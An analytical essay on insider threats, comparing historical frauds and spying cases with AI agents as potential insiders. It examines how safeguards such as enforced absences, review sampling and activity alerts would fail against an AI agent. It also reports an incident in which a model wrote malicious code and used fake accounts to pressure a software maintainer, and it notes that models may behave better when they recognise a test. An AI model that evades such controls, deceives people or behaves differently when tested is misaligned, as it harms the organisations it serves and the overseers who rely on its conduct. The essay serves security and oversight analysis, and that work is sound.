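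Yet the auditors did become suspicious, and they reported their concerns to the trader's supervisor, who also ran the audit department. The supervisor told them to stop raising the matter, in case the trader became frustrated and left. The trader's programming skill had made the evidence hard to find, but he also depended on his supervisor's reluctance to look. Randazzo and colleagues do not record how he was finally caught, but he told them that illegal trades would be easier to detect if traders worked in teams and shared an account.

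The largest loss in the study, just over $691 million, matches what John Rusnak lost at Allfirst, an American subsidiary of Allied Irish Banks. The study also mentions a currency trader who lost his bank more than $600 million between 1997 and 2002, but doesn't make clear whether he was the person behind the largest loss. Rusnak planned his fraud carefully and falsified important bank records, according to The CFO's *Report pinpoints AIB failings* (2002).

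But some of the checks he had to defeat were barely operating. According to Promontory Financial Group and Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz's *Report to the Boards of Allied Irish Banks* (2002), staff did not try to confirm his bogus options with the Asian firms supposedly on the other side of the deals, and did not get exchange rates from an independent source. A few telephone calls might have exposed him, no matter how skilfully he had falsified the records.

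Other notorious traders had a second speciality. The CFA Institute points out that Nick Leeson, Jérôme Kerviel and Kweku Adoboli all had experience of the back office, the department that processes trades once they are made. Adoboli entered fictitious trades that seemed to offset the risk of his real ones, and his knowledge of the bank's systems helped him hide this. Leeson brought down Barings Bank in 1995 with £830 million of losses, and Kerviel lost Société Générale $6.7 billion in 2008.

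These cases are better evidence than the averages that broad skill can raise the limit on harm, because each man understood both how to trade and how colleagues would check the trades. But Leeson also had authority over the people doing the checking, because he ran the back office in Singapore as well as the trading. Kerviel claimed that his managers knew what he was doing and tolerated it while he made money, which they denied. Such traders, like the payroll clerk, must also keep coming to work to maintain the deception.

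Famous frauds are a poor sample because traders who knew nothing about the back office may have tried the same thing and failed within days, too early for anyone to write about them.

### Robert Hanssen's hidden disks

Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow on and off between 1979 and 2001, had an unusually broad set of skills. He was a certified public accountant with a business degree, had worked as a police investigator, and specialised in Soviet counterintelligence. He was also much better with computers than most of his colleagues.

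In 1988 Hanssen began sending computer disks to the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service. Pluta explains in *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint, Arrest Warrant and Search Warrants* that Hanssen hid data on them using "40 track mode", which reformatted a disk so that the data lay on particular tracks and the disk appeared blank to anyone without the right codes. At first the KGB could not read the disks either, and its officers told him so. He had to send a note naming the method and then a fuller explanation.

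The disks had little to do with some of Hanssen's worst betrayals. In 1985, more than two years before he sent the first disk, he gave the KGB the names of two of its own officers who were working for the FBI. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, had already betrayed both officers, and the Soviet authorities executed them. Hanssen also handed over more than 6,000 pages of documents, which mainly required access and a way to carry them out of the building.

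In *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), its report on the case, the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General concluded that Hanssen escaped detection "not because he was extraordinarily clever and crafty" but because the FBI's security was so poor. In 25 years he never took a polygraph test or completed a financial disclosure form, and the FBI repeated his background check only once. He searched the FBI's case system for his own name and address to see whether he was under suspicion. The system recorded these searches, but nobody reviewed the records unless there was already an allegation against someone.

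His technical skill sometimes increased his risk of exposure. FBI computer specialists found that he had tried to install password-breaking software on his work computer. He told the security manager that he had only wanted to connect a colour printer, and he suffered no consequences.

Time limited Hanssen more noticeably. In a 1988 letter to the KGB, he complained that it was "difficult and expensive" to coordinate his flights and explanations while avoiding any pattern of absences that investigators could later match to his contacts with the Russians. This limit loosened from 1995, because his job at the State Department took at most a few hours a day and nobody supervised him.

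Hanssen was finally caught because people in Moscow knew about him, not because he lacked skill or time. He was skilled enough to make a disk look blank. But in late 2000 the FBI received information that identified him, which came from a Russian source, according to the International Spy Museum's *Robert Hanssen's PalmPilot*. The FBI moved him to a post where it could watch him more closely, and arrested him in February 2001.

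### Which harms did lack of skill limit?

A limit is binding if loosening it would allow more harm. The accountant who invented an employee could have stolen more with control of a larger company's payroll, but hardly more by learning to program. The same is true of most of the frauds in these studies, and of leaks and spying by people who already have access to the secrets. Access, authority and weak supervision determined how much damage these insiders could do. Skill limited them only in that they had to be competent at their own jobs.

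Lack of skill probably did restrain frauds that had to survive regular checks. A trader who understands only trading will struggle to produce records that satisfy the people who process the trades. Knowing how trades are processed matters much less where those people don't check the records, or where a manager silences them.

The evidence that lack of skill has held insiders back is strongest for sabotage that destroys many systems at once or takes effect after the insider has left. Very few of the saboteurs held non-technical jobs, and a programming error delayed an attack that could have wiped more than 70 servers. But those attacks also required privileged access, and the studies cannot show how much skill and access each contributed. Almost anyone had the skill for small acts of sabotage, such as deleting a colleague's files.

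Some harms would require several specialities that no ordinary job combines, such as altering a laboratory's results, forging the paperwork and disabling the alarms. The calculation for the clerk's five-step plan suggests that lack of skill should limit these harms the most, but the studies contain too few such attempts to test this. There may be so few because insiders lacked the skills or because hardly anyone wanted to try.

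## Which safeguards depend on these limits?

Some safeguards work well only because insiders have few skills and limited time. They would protect an organisation less well against an insider who had the same access and authority but not those limits. In a few cases the designers have written this reasoning down. US bank supervisors want key staff to take long absences because most frauds need constant attention, and two systems for rating attackers treat a lone attacker as less capable than a team. In other cases we can only infer from how a safeguard works that it relies on these limits.

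Requiring a finance manager to release every payment would still restrain a payroll clerk who never slept. Requiring her to take a holiday achieves much less if she can keep working while away.

### Two weeks away from work

The Federal Reserve, which supervises many American banks, gives the clearest written reasoning for required absences, in which staff stay away for a set period while someone else does their work. Its *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (SR 96-37, 1996) asks banks to keep employees in sensitive posts away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks, on the grounds that most frauds or embezzlements "require the continual presence of the wrongdoer". The Federal Reserve revised the guidance in October 2025, but only to remove references to reputational risk, so its reasoning about fraud still stands.

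The Federal Reserve is most concerned about employees who can carry out transactions, sign on the bank's behalf or access its books. It singles out trading and wire transfers, especially where the same employees also check the records.

Suppose the payroll clerk is collecting the wages of thirty invented employees and has to take two weeks off. Queries about them now go to a colleague who has never heard the cover stories. Whether this exposes her depends on four conditions in the guidance:

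- The employer must cut off her remote access. Otherwise she could answer queries and correct entries from a hotel.
- Colleagues must not carry out her instructions. Otherwise she could ring the office and tell somebody to leave certain entries alone.
- Another employee must do her daily work. The Federal Reserve considers this the most important condition, because it brings unusual activity to light. If the work simply waited for her, she could deal with the queries when she got back.
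- The absence must last long enough for all pending transactions to clear, so two weeks is a minimum. A false payment that nobody checks until the twentieth day would survive a two-week holiday.

These conditions mainly depend on the clerk's limited working hours, because she cannot keep hiding the fraud when she is not working. They also depend on her lack of skill, though the Federal Reserve does not mention this. A clerk who could program might leave software running that kept the false entries consistent while she was away, without remote access or a colleague's help. The Federal Reserve does tell auditors to watch for ways around the rule, but the colleague covering her payroll work might not know how to find a hidden program.

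Small banks may rotate staff continuously between assignments instead. Managers may also grant exceptions if they document them and tell the internal auditors. These exceptions are a weak point because the employee who most wants one may have something to hide.

The Federal Reserve gives no figures to support its claim about most frauds. A required absence also would not stop someone who stole the money in an afternoon and never came back.

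### Two traders who avoided holidays

The Federal Reserve sent its letter "in light of recent events involving significant trading losses", without naming them. Fourteen months earlier, the Federal Reserve (1995) and New York's banking regulator had issued an enforcement order against Daiwa, a Japanese bank, over unauthorised trading by Toshihide Iguchi, an official at its New York branch. According to Time's *A Blown Billion*, prosecutors accused him of making 30,000 unauthorised transactions over 11 years, or about 11 every working day, to cover up losses that reached $1.1 billion. When he lost money, he allegedly sold bonds belonging to the bank or its customers and forged documents to make the sales look authorised.

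Time reported that Iguchi took few holidays, each lasting several days, and The Independent reported that he almost never took more than two or three days off at a time. His superiors saw this as a sign of diligence. After the losses came to light, Daiwa officials concluded that he had been terrified of discovery.

Two weeks' absence might well have exposed Iguchi, because whoever did his work would have had to account for the missing bonds. Daiwa had also neglected segregation of duties, which means splitting a sensitive process so that no one person controls all of it. Iguchi had spent eight years doing the paperwork for bond trades before he became a trader in 1984. Time reported that he kept doing the books afterwards because the office was small.

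Between 1992 and 1994, Federal Reserve examiners repeatedly warned Daiwa about the branch's controls, and told it that Iguchi should no longer do both jobs. Alan Greenspan, the Federal Reserve's chairman, later admitted that "some clues were missed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Banking & Finance* (1995). The examiners had not focused on the possibility that Iguchi was using his two roles to hide the misuse of customers' money.

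Segregation of duties depends less on human limits than a required absence does. An independent bookkeeper could have noticed the missing bonds even if Iguchi never took a day off. But the safeguard would have failed if he had been skilled enough to break into the bookkeeper's records or had persuaded the bookkeeper to help.

Jérôme Kerviel's fraud at the French bank Société Générale shows more clearly why a wrongdoer may have to be present. In *Mission Green* (2008), the bank's internal investigators counted 947 fictitious transactions that hid the risk he was taking, another 115 that hid his profits, and at least nine false accounting adjustments. He had to cancel each fictitious trade before anyone tried to confirm or settle it, then enter a new one in its place. The investigators thought this was probably a "major workload" on top of his real job.

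In January 2008, risk staff noticed that eight of Kerviel's trades appeared to expose the bank to an enormous risk with a single trading partner. A support employee asked him about them and later admitted not understanding his jargon-filled explanation. The next day Kerviel cancelled the trades, and the risk staff considered the problem solved. But the accounts department had already received a copy of the data, which it used to calculate how much capital the bank needed, and the result led to his discovery. If he had been on leave without access to the bank's systems, he couldn't have cancelled the trades, and somebody else would have had to explain them.

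Kerviel's manager's manager formally raised Kerviel's reluctance to take holidays four times, twice in annual appraisals, but nothing changed. Kerviel repeatedly cited his father's death, and the manager accepted this.

Even two weeks of enforced leave might have been too short. Some of the fictitious trades were due to take effect about a month after he entered them, and the bank normally sought confirmation only five days before that date. If he had entered one just before leaving, it could have gone unconfirmed for more than three weeks. His trading assistant entered almost 15% of the fictitious trades, so the ban on passing instructions through colleagues would have mattered too.

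### Ratings that count people and time

A threat rating helps an organisation decide how strong its defences should be, so if the rating is too low, the defences may be too weak.

Duggan, Thomas and colleagues designed a "generic threat matrix" for Sandia National Laboratories, which does security research for the US government, in *Categorizing Threat* (2007). They designed it so that intelligence agencies could tell power companies how capable an attacker was without revealing classified details. The matrix has eight levels, from the most dangerous attackers at Level 1 to the least dangerous at Level 8. According to *Cyber Threat Metrics* (Mateski, Trevino and colleagues, 2012), it had by then become part of a method for assessing threats to US civilian agencies.

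The matrix describes an attacker by intensity (how much they will risk), stealth, time available for an attack, number of technical personnel, knowledge of computers and of physical systems, and access. Access means being able to place a group member inside a restricted system. Time ranges from days to decades, and personnel from "Ones" to "Hundreds". Duggan and colleagues based the levels on professional judgement and case studies, with no statistical test.

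Duggan and colleagues explicitly assume that an attacker with only "Ones" of technical personnel, such as someone working alone, "will not have high Knowledge", because so few people have little capacity to share information or run a research programme. This assumption is about human beings, and it is fairly loose even for them. Duggan and colleagues also claim that groups with more technical personnel necessarily have greater knowledge, but their own Level 7 attackers have tens of people and low knowledge, while their Level 6 attackers have only a few people and medium knowledge.

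If one AI agent can do the work of tens of specialists, including computer security experts, an assessor could rate it by the work it can do, or count it as one actor and apply the assumption about knowledge. The table compares both ratings with the three nearest levels.

| | Intensity | Stealth | Time | Technical personnel | Computer knowledge | Physical knowledge | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
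| Level 4 | Medium | High | Weeks to months | Tens | High | Medium | Medium |
| Level 5 | High | Medium | Weeks to months | Tens | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Level 6 | Medium | Medium | Weeks to months | Ones | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Agent rated by its work | Medium | Medium | Weeks to months | Tens | High | Medium | Medium |
| Agent rated as one actor | Medium | Medium | Weeks to months | Ones | Medium | Medium | Medium |

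Duggan and colleagues advise assessors to choose the level with the most similar profile. If an assessor rates the agent by its work, it differs from Level 4 in only one column and belongs there. Counting the agent as one individual instead drops it two levels, to Level 6, because its profile then differs from that level in only one column.

An assessor could avoid this mistake, because Duggan and colleagues explain that the personnel labels are relative and need not match the actual number of people, and they recommend updating the matrix periodically. But they also treat technology as a "multiplier", which can make attackers more capable without changing their level. An assessor who regarded AI as one more tool that a human attacker uses would leave the rating unchanged, however much the tool helped.

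The matrix never suited insiders, who already have access and don't need to place anyone inside. In *Threat Analysis Framework*, a presentation of the wider Sandia project, Michalski (2007) advised people devising attack scenarios to "stay away from insider, if possible".

A newer rating system does include insiders. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), sorts attackers into five levels of "operational capacity". The study covers how to prevent theft of the learned parameters of advanced AI models. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) use the same levels in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* to consider how to protect the techniques behind such models. Each level covers operations up to roughly the following scale.

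| Level | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million |
| OC4 | 100 people from various professions | A year | $10 million |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, years ahead of publicly known methods | Years | $1 billion |

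RAND puts insiders in OC3 alongside criminal hacking groups because defending against either takes a similar investment, although a single insider would belong in one of the bottom two levels by numbers alone. Insiders' access makes up for their individual limits. Under RAND's definition, they have far less expertise and fewer resources than the ten professionals, but significant access to sensitive material.

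An AI agent might have both the access of a senior researcher and the expertise of ten professional hackers, a combination that OC3 does not describe. Suppose a theft has two independent steps, one that mainly requires access and one that mainly requires hacking skill. An insider has a 90% chance of completing the access step and a 30% chance of completing the hacking step, and an outside group has the reverse. Each has a 27% chance of completing both steps. An agent with a 90% chance at each step would have an 81% chance.

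The higher OC4 category would not quite fit the agent either. Even if the agent could do as much work as 100 specialists do in a year, it would not necessarily have OC4 attackers' other resources, such as legal cover from a government or the ability to intercept communications.

This gap may affect RAND's labels more than its defences. RAND asked experts how feasible each method of attack was at each level, and based the score on the actor in that level who was best at that method. The defences for OC3 should therefore address the strengths of both insiders and hackers. An agent with both sets of strengths would still meet a defence at each step, but would be more likely to get through all of them. RAND acknowledges that a single scale simplifies attackers, and invites readers to adapt their defences when a threat doesn't match a level.

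### Safeguards that seem to rely on the limits

The claim that the following safeguards rely on these limits is an inference. Organisations adopt these practices for other reasons too, such as convenience or catching honest mistakes, and may never have considered what would happen if an insider had more time or skill.

| Safeguard | Limit it relies on | What fails without the limit |
|---|---|---|
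| Leaving most internal files open to staff | Attention: nobody can read them all | An insider can find the few damaging files among the harmless ones |
| Having someone review each piece of work | Working hours: authors work slowly enough for reviewers to keep up | Reviewers skip some work or check it less carefully |
| Narrowing down suspects by rare skill | Skill: few people could have done it | Everyone with access remains a suspect |
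| Looking for unusual hours or volumes of activity | Working hours: people go home and get through a limited amount | Alerts become constant, or managers raise the thresholds until they miss real abuse |

**Open files.** Restricting files takes effort and makes it harder for colleagues to help one another, so an employer may leave old reports and messages open to most of the staff. This seems fairly safe if an insider would need about forty years of spare time to read a million pages. The protection was already imperfect because staff can search for keywords, as Robert Hanssen did at the FBI. But they need to know which words to look for. Software that can read the whole archive might recognise an important document the insider would never have thought to search for.

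Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an AI company's internal coding assistant, with access to most of the company's code, might reveal restricted information to an employee who is not entitled to see it. Security staff at leading AI companies told them this was a growing concern. The most valuable techniques are often simple enough to explain in a short conversation, so a single paragraph in a huge archive could be worth stealing.

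The main proposed remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that each person or system can reach only part of it. This works even if the insider can read everything within reach. But it also makes collaboration harder and slows research, which is one reason organisations leave files open.

**Review.** Suppose a payroll clerk makes 40 changes a month and the finance manager has time to check 50. The manager can check every change. If an AI agent replaces the clerk and makes 400 changes, the manager can check only one in eight. If the manager picks changes at random, a single false entry has a 12.5% chance of being checked. With ten false entries, the chance of checking at least one is about 74%. Random checks therefore offer reasonable protection against repeated fraud, but very little against one large theft.

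Société Générale had a similar problem without AI. Its investigators reported that trading volumes in Kerviel's division had doubled in twelve months, while the number of traders and other front-office staff had risen from 4 to 23 in two years. The department that processed and checked trades was chronically short of people. *Reports highlight SG weaknesses* quotes a review of the bank's controls by the accountancy firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, which found a "mismatch" between the resources for control staff and the amount of trading.

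Overwork only partly explains why the control staff missed the fraud. Société Générale's investigators found that the staff had nearly always followed the official procedures but seldom looked further. The bank also had no checks on cancelled trades, and such checks would probably have exposed Kerviel. More reviewers would not have helped much if nobody had told them to look at cancellations. The case does show how quickly growth can outpace the people who check the work. The bank's growth came partly from hiring, whereas AI systems that write code can give reviewers more to check without any new staff.

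**Rare skills.** In autumn 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American politicians and news organisations, killing five people and making 17 others ill. According to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), investigators looked into more than 1,000 possible suspects. The spores were so pure and concentrated that the sender "must have possessed significant technical skill". Investigators therefore looked for people with laboratory experience and knowledge of how to produce anthrax, as well as access to the right strain, a motive or a history of suspicious behaviour.

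Hundreds of people met at least one of these criteria, and investigators spent years ruling nearly all of them out. In 2007, genetic tests led investigators to conclude that the spores came from a single flask at an American army laboratory. Very few people had ever had access to the flask, so the list of suspects became much shorter.

Steven Hatfill had worked at the laboratory, had access to the strain, and seemed to know how someone could spread anthrax by post. He became widely known as a person of interest in 2002, but investigators later excluded him because he had never had access to the rooms that held the flask.

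After 2007, investigators still considered whether each person with access to the flask had the skill to produce the spores, and they also checked alibis, laboratory notebooks and emails. They concluded that Bruce Ivins, the scientist who looked after the flask, had acted alone. He killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. A National Academies committee that reviewed the science discussed how hard it was to quantify the strength of the link between the letters and the flask.

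The inquiry therefore supports only the modest claim that rare skill can help narrow down suspects, and records of access may help much more. If 200 people have access to a laboratory and only ten know how to commit a particular crime there, investigators can start with those ten. If AI could give the other 190 the same ability, all 200 would remain under suspicion. Skill would not help investigators tell apart 200 AI agents that run on the same model, because they would all have the same abilities.

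Night work can be a useful clue in an insider investigation because most people go home. In the anthrax case, the Department of Justice considered Ivins's laboratory hours just before each mailing suspicious, and its *Amerithrax Documents* include a chart of his hours there at night. Working at night is not a clue when the insider is an AI agent that runs around the clock.

Genuine accounting adjustments rarely exceeded €1 million, while several of Kerviel's false ones were in the hundreds of millions. The bank checked them only at the end of each month, and by then he had cancelled them. An automatic alert for unusually large adjustments could have caught him, but only because ordinary ones were so much smaller.

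Suppose a clerk typically opens 50 files a day, and the employer sets an alert for anyone who opens more than 500. An AI agent doing honest work might open 20,000 and trigger the alert every day. If the employer raises the threshold to 25,000 to avoid false alarms, the agent can open another 5,000 files without triggering it, a hundred times as many as the clerk opens in a normal day. Magklaras and Furnell's measure of computer skill would have a similar problem, because it awards points for running many programs at once and an agent could reach the maximum by doing its job.

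The employer could instead compare the agent with its own past behaviour. If the agent did much the same thing every day, even a small change would stand out. The comparison would work badly if the agent's duties changed from hour to hour, or if the agent had been copying files since its first day and the employer had mistaken this for normal work.

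## Do AI systems have the breadth of skill that one person lacks?

The best AI models now know more subjects than any employee, but they work to a professional standard in only some of them. There is much less evidence on whether a model can combine several specialities in one harmful plan, and only that ability would remove the skill limit.

Knowing about a skill, performing it well and combining it with other skills are different abilities. A payroll clerk may have read about forgery but be unable to forge a passport that fools an expert. Combining skills would mean forging the passport, altering the database log and persuading the finance manager to skip the monthly check, while keeping every name and date consistent. Most tests of AI models cover knowledge or performance, usually one task at a time, so a model could do well on all of them and still contradict its own cover story halfway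 through a scheme.

### What AI models know

Humanity's Last Exam tests knowledge and reasoning with expert-written questions in more than a hundred subjects. The best model scored 8% when Phan and colleagues introduced the exam in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable could use tools during the exam, which may explain some of the rise. Each question has a definite answer and contains what the model needs to know about the problem, whereas an insider has to work out what the problem is before solving it.

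*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to real work, though only in theoretical physics. It consists of 50 research calculations, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the final answers right, at an average cost of under $3 each. The calculations were unpublished, so the model could not have memorised the answers. Several of its correct answers looked wrong at first because the human solutions contained errors. But the test leaves out choosing and defining the problems, which is a large part of a physicist's job.

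Fable 5.2 has also done expert work in several very different fields. Anthropic reports that during testing it designed three working electronic devices, solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, and in 30 hours put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. A person would need years of training for each of these tasks. Jones's inventors each had to learn everything from scratch, whereas a developer trains a model once and every copy has the same knowledge. However, Anthropic chose which successes to publicise, so these examples show the model's range but not how often it fails.

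Some gaps in a model's range of skills are deliberate. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that restrict help with cybersecurity and biology. Approved organisations can apply to use Mythos for legitimate work in those fields. An employer that uses Mythos may therefore have a more broadly skilled insider than one that uses Fable.

### How well they work in different occupations

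GDPval, a widely used test of office work, draws its tasks from 44 occupations in nine sectors of the American economy. Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with expert-written tasks, has made an extended version and published scores on both versions.

| Model | Original GDPval | Mercor's extended version |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
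| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |

Every model did worse on the extended version, and Fable 5 went from last place to first. The new tasks may be harder. Some developers may also have trained their models on work resembling the public tasks, in which case the original scores overstate how well those models would do in an unfamiliar job.

Even the extended version may overstate the models' skill. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) concluded that the tasks in GDPval and two similar tests were too self-contained for high scores to mean that AI could do a whole job. The steps in a malicious insider's plan also affect one another, since a false entry in one system can cause trouble in another.

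AI systems fail more often on freelance projects. The Remote Labor Index tests them on projects in areas such as architecture, graphic design, video, audio, data analysis and web applications. A project counts as automated only if human judges find the AI's work at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 automated 15.8% of the projects and Opus 4.8 automated 8.3%, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the test began. Part of the improvement came from better supporting software.

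Specialist work can be harder still. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a test covering 11 fields, including chip design, cybersecurity, biology, finance, law and materials science. When the test launched in early November 2026, the best model scored 12%. Kan and colleagues chose fields where they expected the most advanced AI to be most valuable, so a model with a low score may still have the ordinary competence a clerk's fraud might need. The test has 206 tasks, or about 19 per field, which is too few to conclude much about any one field.

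The models also have different strengths and weaknesses. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch AI's index of mathematical ability but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 by three points in software engineering. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) found that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took first place on GDPx in late November but was still bad at software engineering. An employer therefore can't infer what an agent could do in one department from how well it works in another.

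The test closest to the payroll clerk's job has agents do work with many connected steps in business software. It covers eight areas, including human resources, IT support and customer service. Agents are scored on whether the databases end up in the right state, however they got there. When Artificial Analysis (2026) ran the test in July, Fable 5 led with 51% and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 50%. An agent that leaves the records wrong about half the time would do a payroll clerk's job badly, and it would also be bad at embezzling, because wrong records attract questions that could expose the fraud.

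Agents have improved quickly at operating ordinary software. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes a February experiment in which one agent struggled to copy an article from one website to another, and a second copied the text but invented the footnotes. Later that year, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, and took roughly 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

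### Epoch AI's test of its own work

Epoch AI has also tested whether models could do its own staff's jobs. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the standard expected of an employee on any task.

In an earlier round of the test, in October, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and planning research. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, explain that each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. Each model had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

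Graders checked the models' work against requirements that they would also apply to an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of these requirements on average. Only a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task. A model that scores 65% may have met the easy requirements and missed the hard ones, so it isn't necessarily two-thirds of the way there.

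In November, GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, while Fable 5.2 averaged about 82%. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the two models roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single scale, and Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on it. Models with similar general ability can evidently differ a great deal at a particular organisation's work.

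Hong found that models in the November round tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempts and struggle to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre, but they fell short of an employee.

In October, GPT-6 Astra made an error that would be especially damaging to a secret scheme. While running a pilot experiment, it set the limit on the length of other models' output too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models. An embezzler who misread evidence in the same way might take a colleague's silence for trust when the colleague had gone to the auditors.

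No model passed any task, but Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that work. Leaving out tasks that models can do makes the models look less capable. Epoch's work is also only a small sample of what organisations do.

A wrongful act usually has to meet a different standard from a research report. A forged payslip may only have to satisfy a busy manager with fifty others to check. Fable 5.1 failed a design task because it produced a cluttered chart that no Epoch designer would publish, but a cluttered spreadsheet might pass unnoticed in a finance department, or even discourage questions. Epoch's results are a better guide to whether an AI system's work would pass when an expert, such as an auditor, will examine it closely.

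We also can't put Epoch's percentages into the earlier calculation for the payroll clerk's five-step plan, because that calculation uses the chance that each step succeeds. A model that meets 82% of the requirements on every task could fail every task, or succeed at all of them if the missing 18% didn't matter to the person checking. Epoch also allowed only one attempt, whereas an insider working in private can retry if it can tell that the first attempt was bad. The models' preference for their own work suggests that they often can't tell.

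### An AI model that combined hacking and deception

The clearest evidence that a model can combine specialities in a harmful plan comes from a cybersecurity test that went wrong in July 2026. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reports that no harm resulted.

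Mythos 5 used programming skill to write the code and fake accounts to attempt social manipulation, skills that usually belong to different people. The fake accounts also let it simulate a group without the risk of recruiting anyone.

The institute had given Mythos 5 internet access and switched off its cybersecurity safeguards, so the incident shows what the underlying model could attempt. The version ordinary customers use might have refused. Mythos 5 was also an outsider to the software project and needed the maintainer to accept its code. An AI agent that already had permission to change the code would have had less need to persuade anyone.

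The institute later replayed the scenario to find out why the model had behaved this way. The model did not attack less often when it was told that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. Yet when researchers asked it separately about such an attack, it often said the attack would be harmful. The model did not reliably apply its knowledge of ethics, or of other subjects, while carrying out a task.

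Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Some of the improvement may come from recognising the test, so we can't assume they would behave as well in a real job. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) calls Mythos 5's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

We cannot estimate from a single incident how often such a plan would work. The incident also involved only two specialities, and the payroll clerk's scheme needs five. The break-in at Hugging Face, also in July 2026, does not help much with this question either, because hundreds of agents took part and it is hard to separate the effect of each agent's breadth of skill from the effect of their number.

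### How people did something similar to XZ Utils

Between 2021 and 2024, a human campaign used the same combination of code and social pressure against XZ Utils, a free file-compression program included in most versions of the Linux operating system. Russ Cox, a software engineer, reconstructed the campaign from public records in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024).

In October 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless improvement, and many more followed. The next spring, other accounts complained that the maintainer, Lasse Collin, was too slow and should hand over some control. Collin replied that he was doing the work unpaid and had long-term mental health problems. By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could add code to the project directly, and from March 2023 also published new versions.

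In February 2024, Jia Tan hid a backdoor in files that looked like test data and released a version of the program that contained it. On some Linux systems, the backdoor would have let whoever held a secret key run commands through SSH, the standard tool for logging in to computers remotely. Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, found it about five weeks later, before it reached most users. He explained in a 2024 message to a security mailing list that he had noticed logins using a surprising amount of processing power and taking about half a second too long.

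The xz Utils backdoor campaign took several skills that seldom go together. Jia Tan had to write improvements that an experienced maintainer would accept, understand how Linux distributions assemble their software, and hide code from people who read code for a living. Somebody also had to write convincing complaints to the maintainer. Jia Tan may have been one person or a team, so the campaign doesn't prove that any one human had all these skills.

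Jia Tan's first contribution to XZ Utils came nearly two and a half years before the backdoor. Jia Tan started as an outsider, spent much of that time earning trust through useful work, and only had the access the plan required after becoming an insider. Mythos 5 tried a similar combination in a test, without the years of honest contributions, so a single model can now attempt both kinds of work. But the XZ Utils case suggests that a maintainer's trust may be harder to obtain than the skills.

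The backdoor's discovery also shows how weakness in one skill can ruin a long plan. Jia Tan fooled the maintainer and several Linux distributions, but the malicious code ran slowly enough that an engineer working on something else noticed. An attacker with more expertise in software performance might have avoided this. A broadly skilled AI model might have that expertise, but the models in Epoch's tests tended to stop at their first attempt, which would make them less likely to find such a flaw.

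### Which of the clerk's missing skills can AI supply?

AI models are strongest in programming, mathematics, data analysis and finding weaknesses in software. Even models that anyone can download have serious hacking skill. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which one such model, GLM 5.3, produced working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked out the weaknesses from security fixes that had not yet reached users.

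Models are less dependable at visual design, planning research and noticing problems that nobody has mentioned. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work, a client asks whether to sell her flat in October 2026 or January 2027. One agent correctly found that she would qualify for a large tax exemption on either date, but it didn't warn her that she would lose the exemption if the sale slipped past August 2027. Someone running a fraud has to anticipate many such deadlines without being given a list.

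The table applies this evidence to the five steps of the payroll clerk's scheme. The assessments are rough, because nobody has tested models on this plan.

| Step | Likely ability of a late-2026 model | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the invented employees convincingly | Moderate | Agents complete about half of the workflows in tests of business software |
| Forge their identity papers | Uneven | Models write well but are less reliable at visual work |
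| Alter the database log | Strong | Programming and security are among their best fields |
| Talk the finance manager out of the monthly check | Uncertain | Mythos 5 tried to pressure a maintainer, but success depends on knowing the person |
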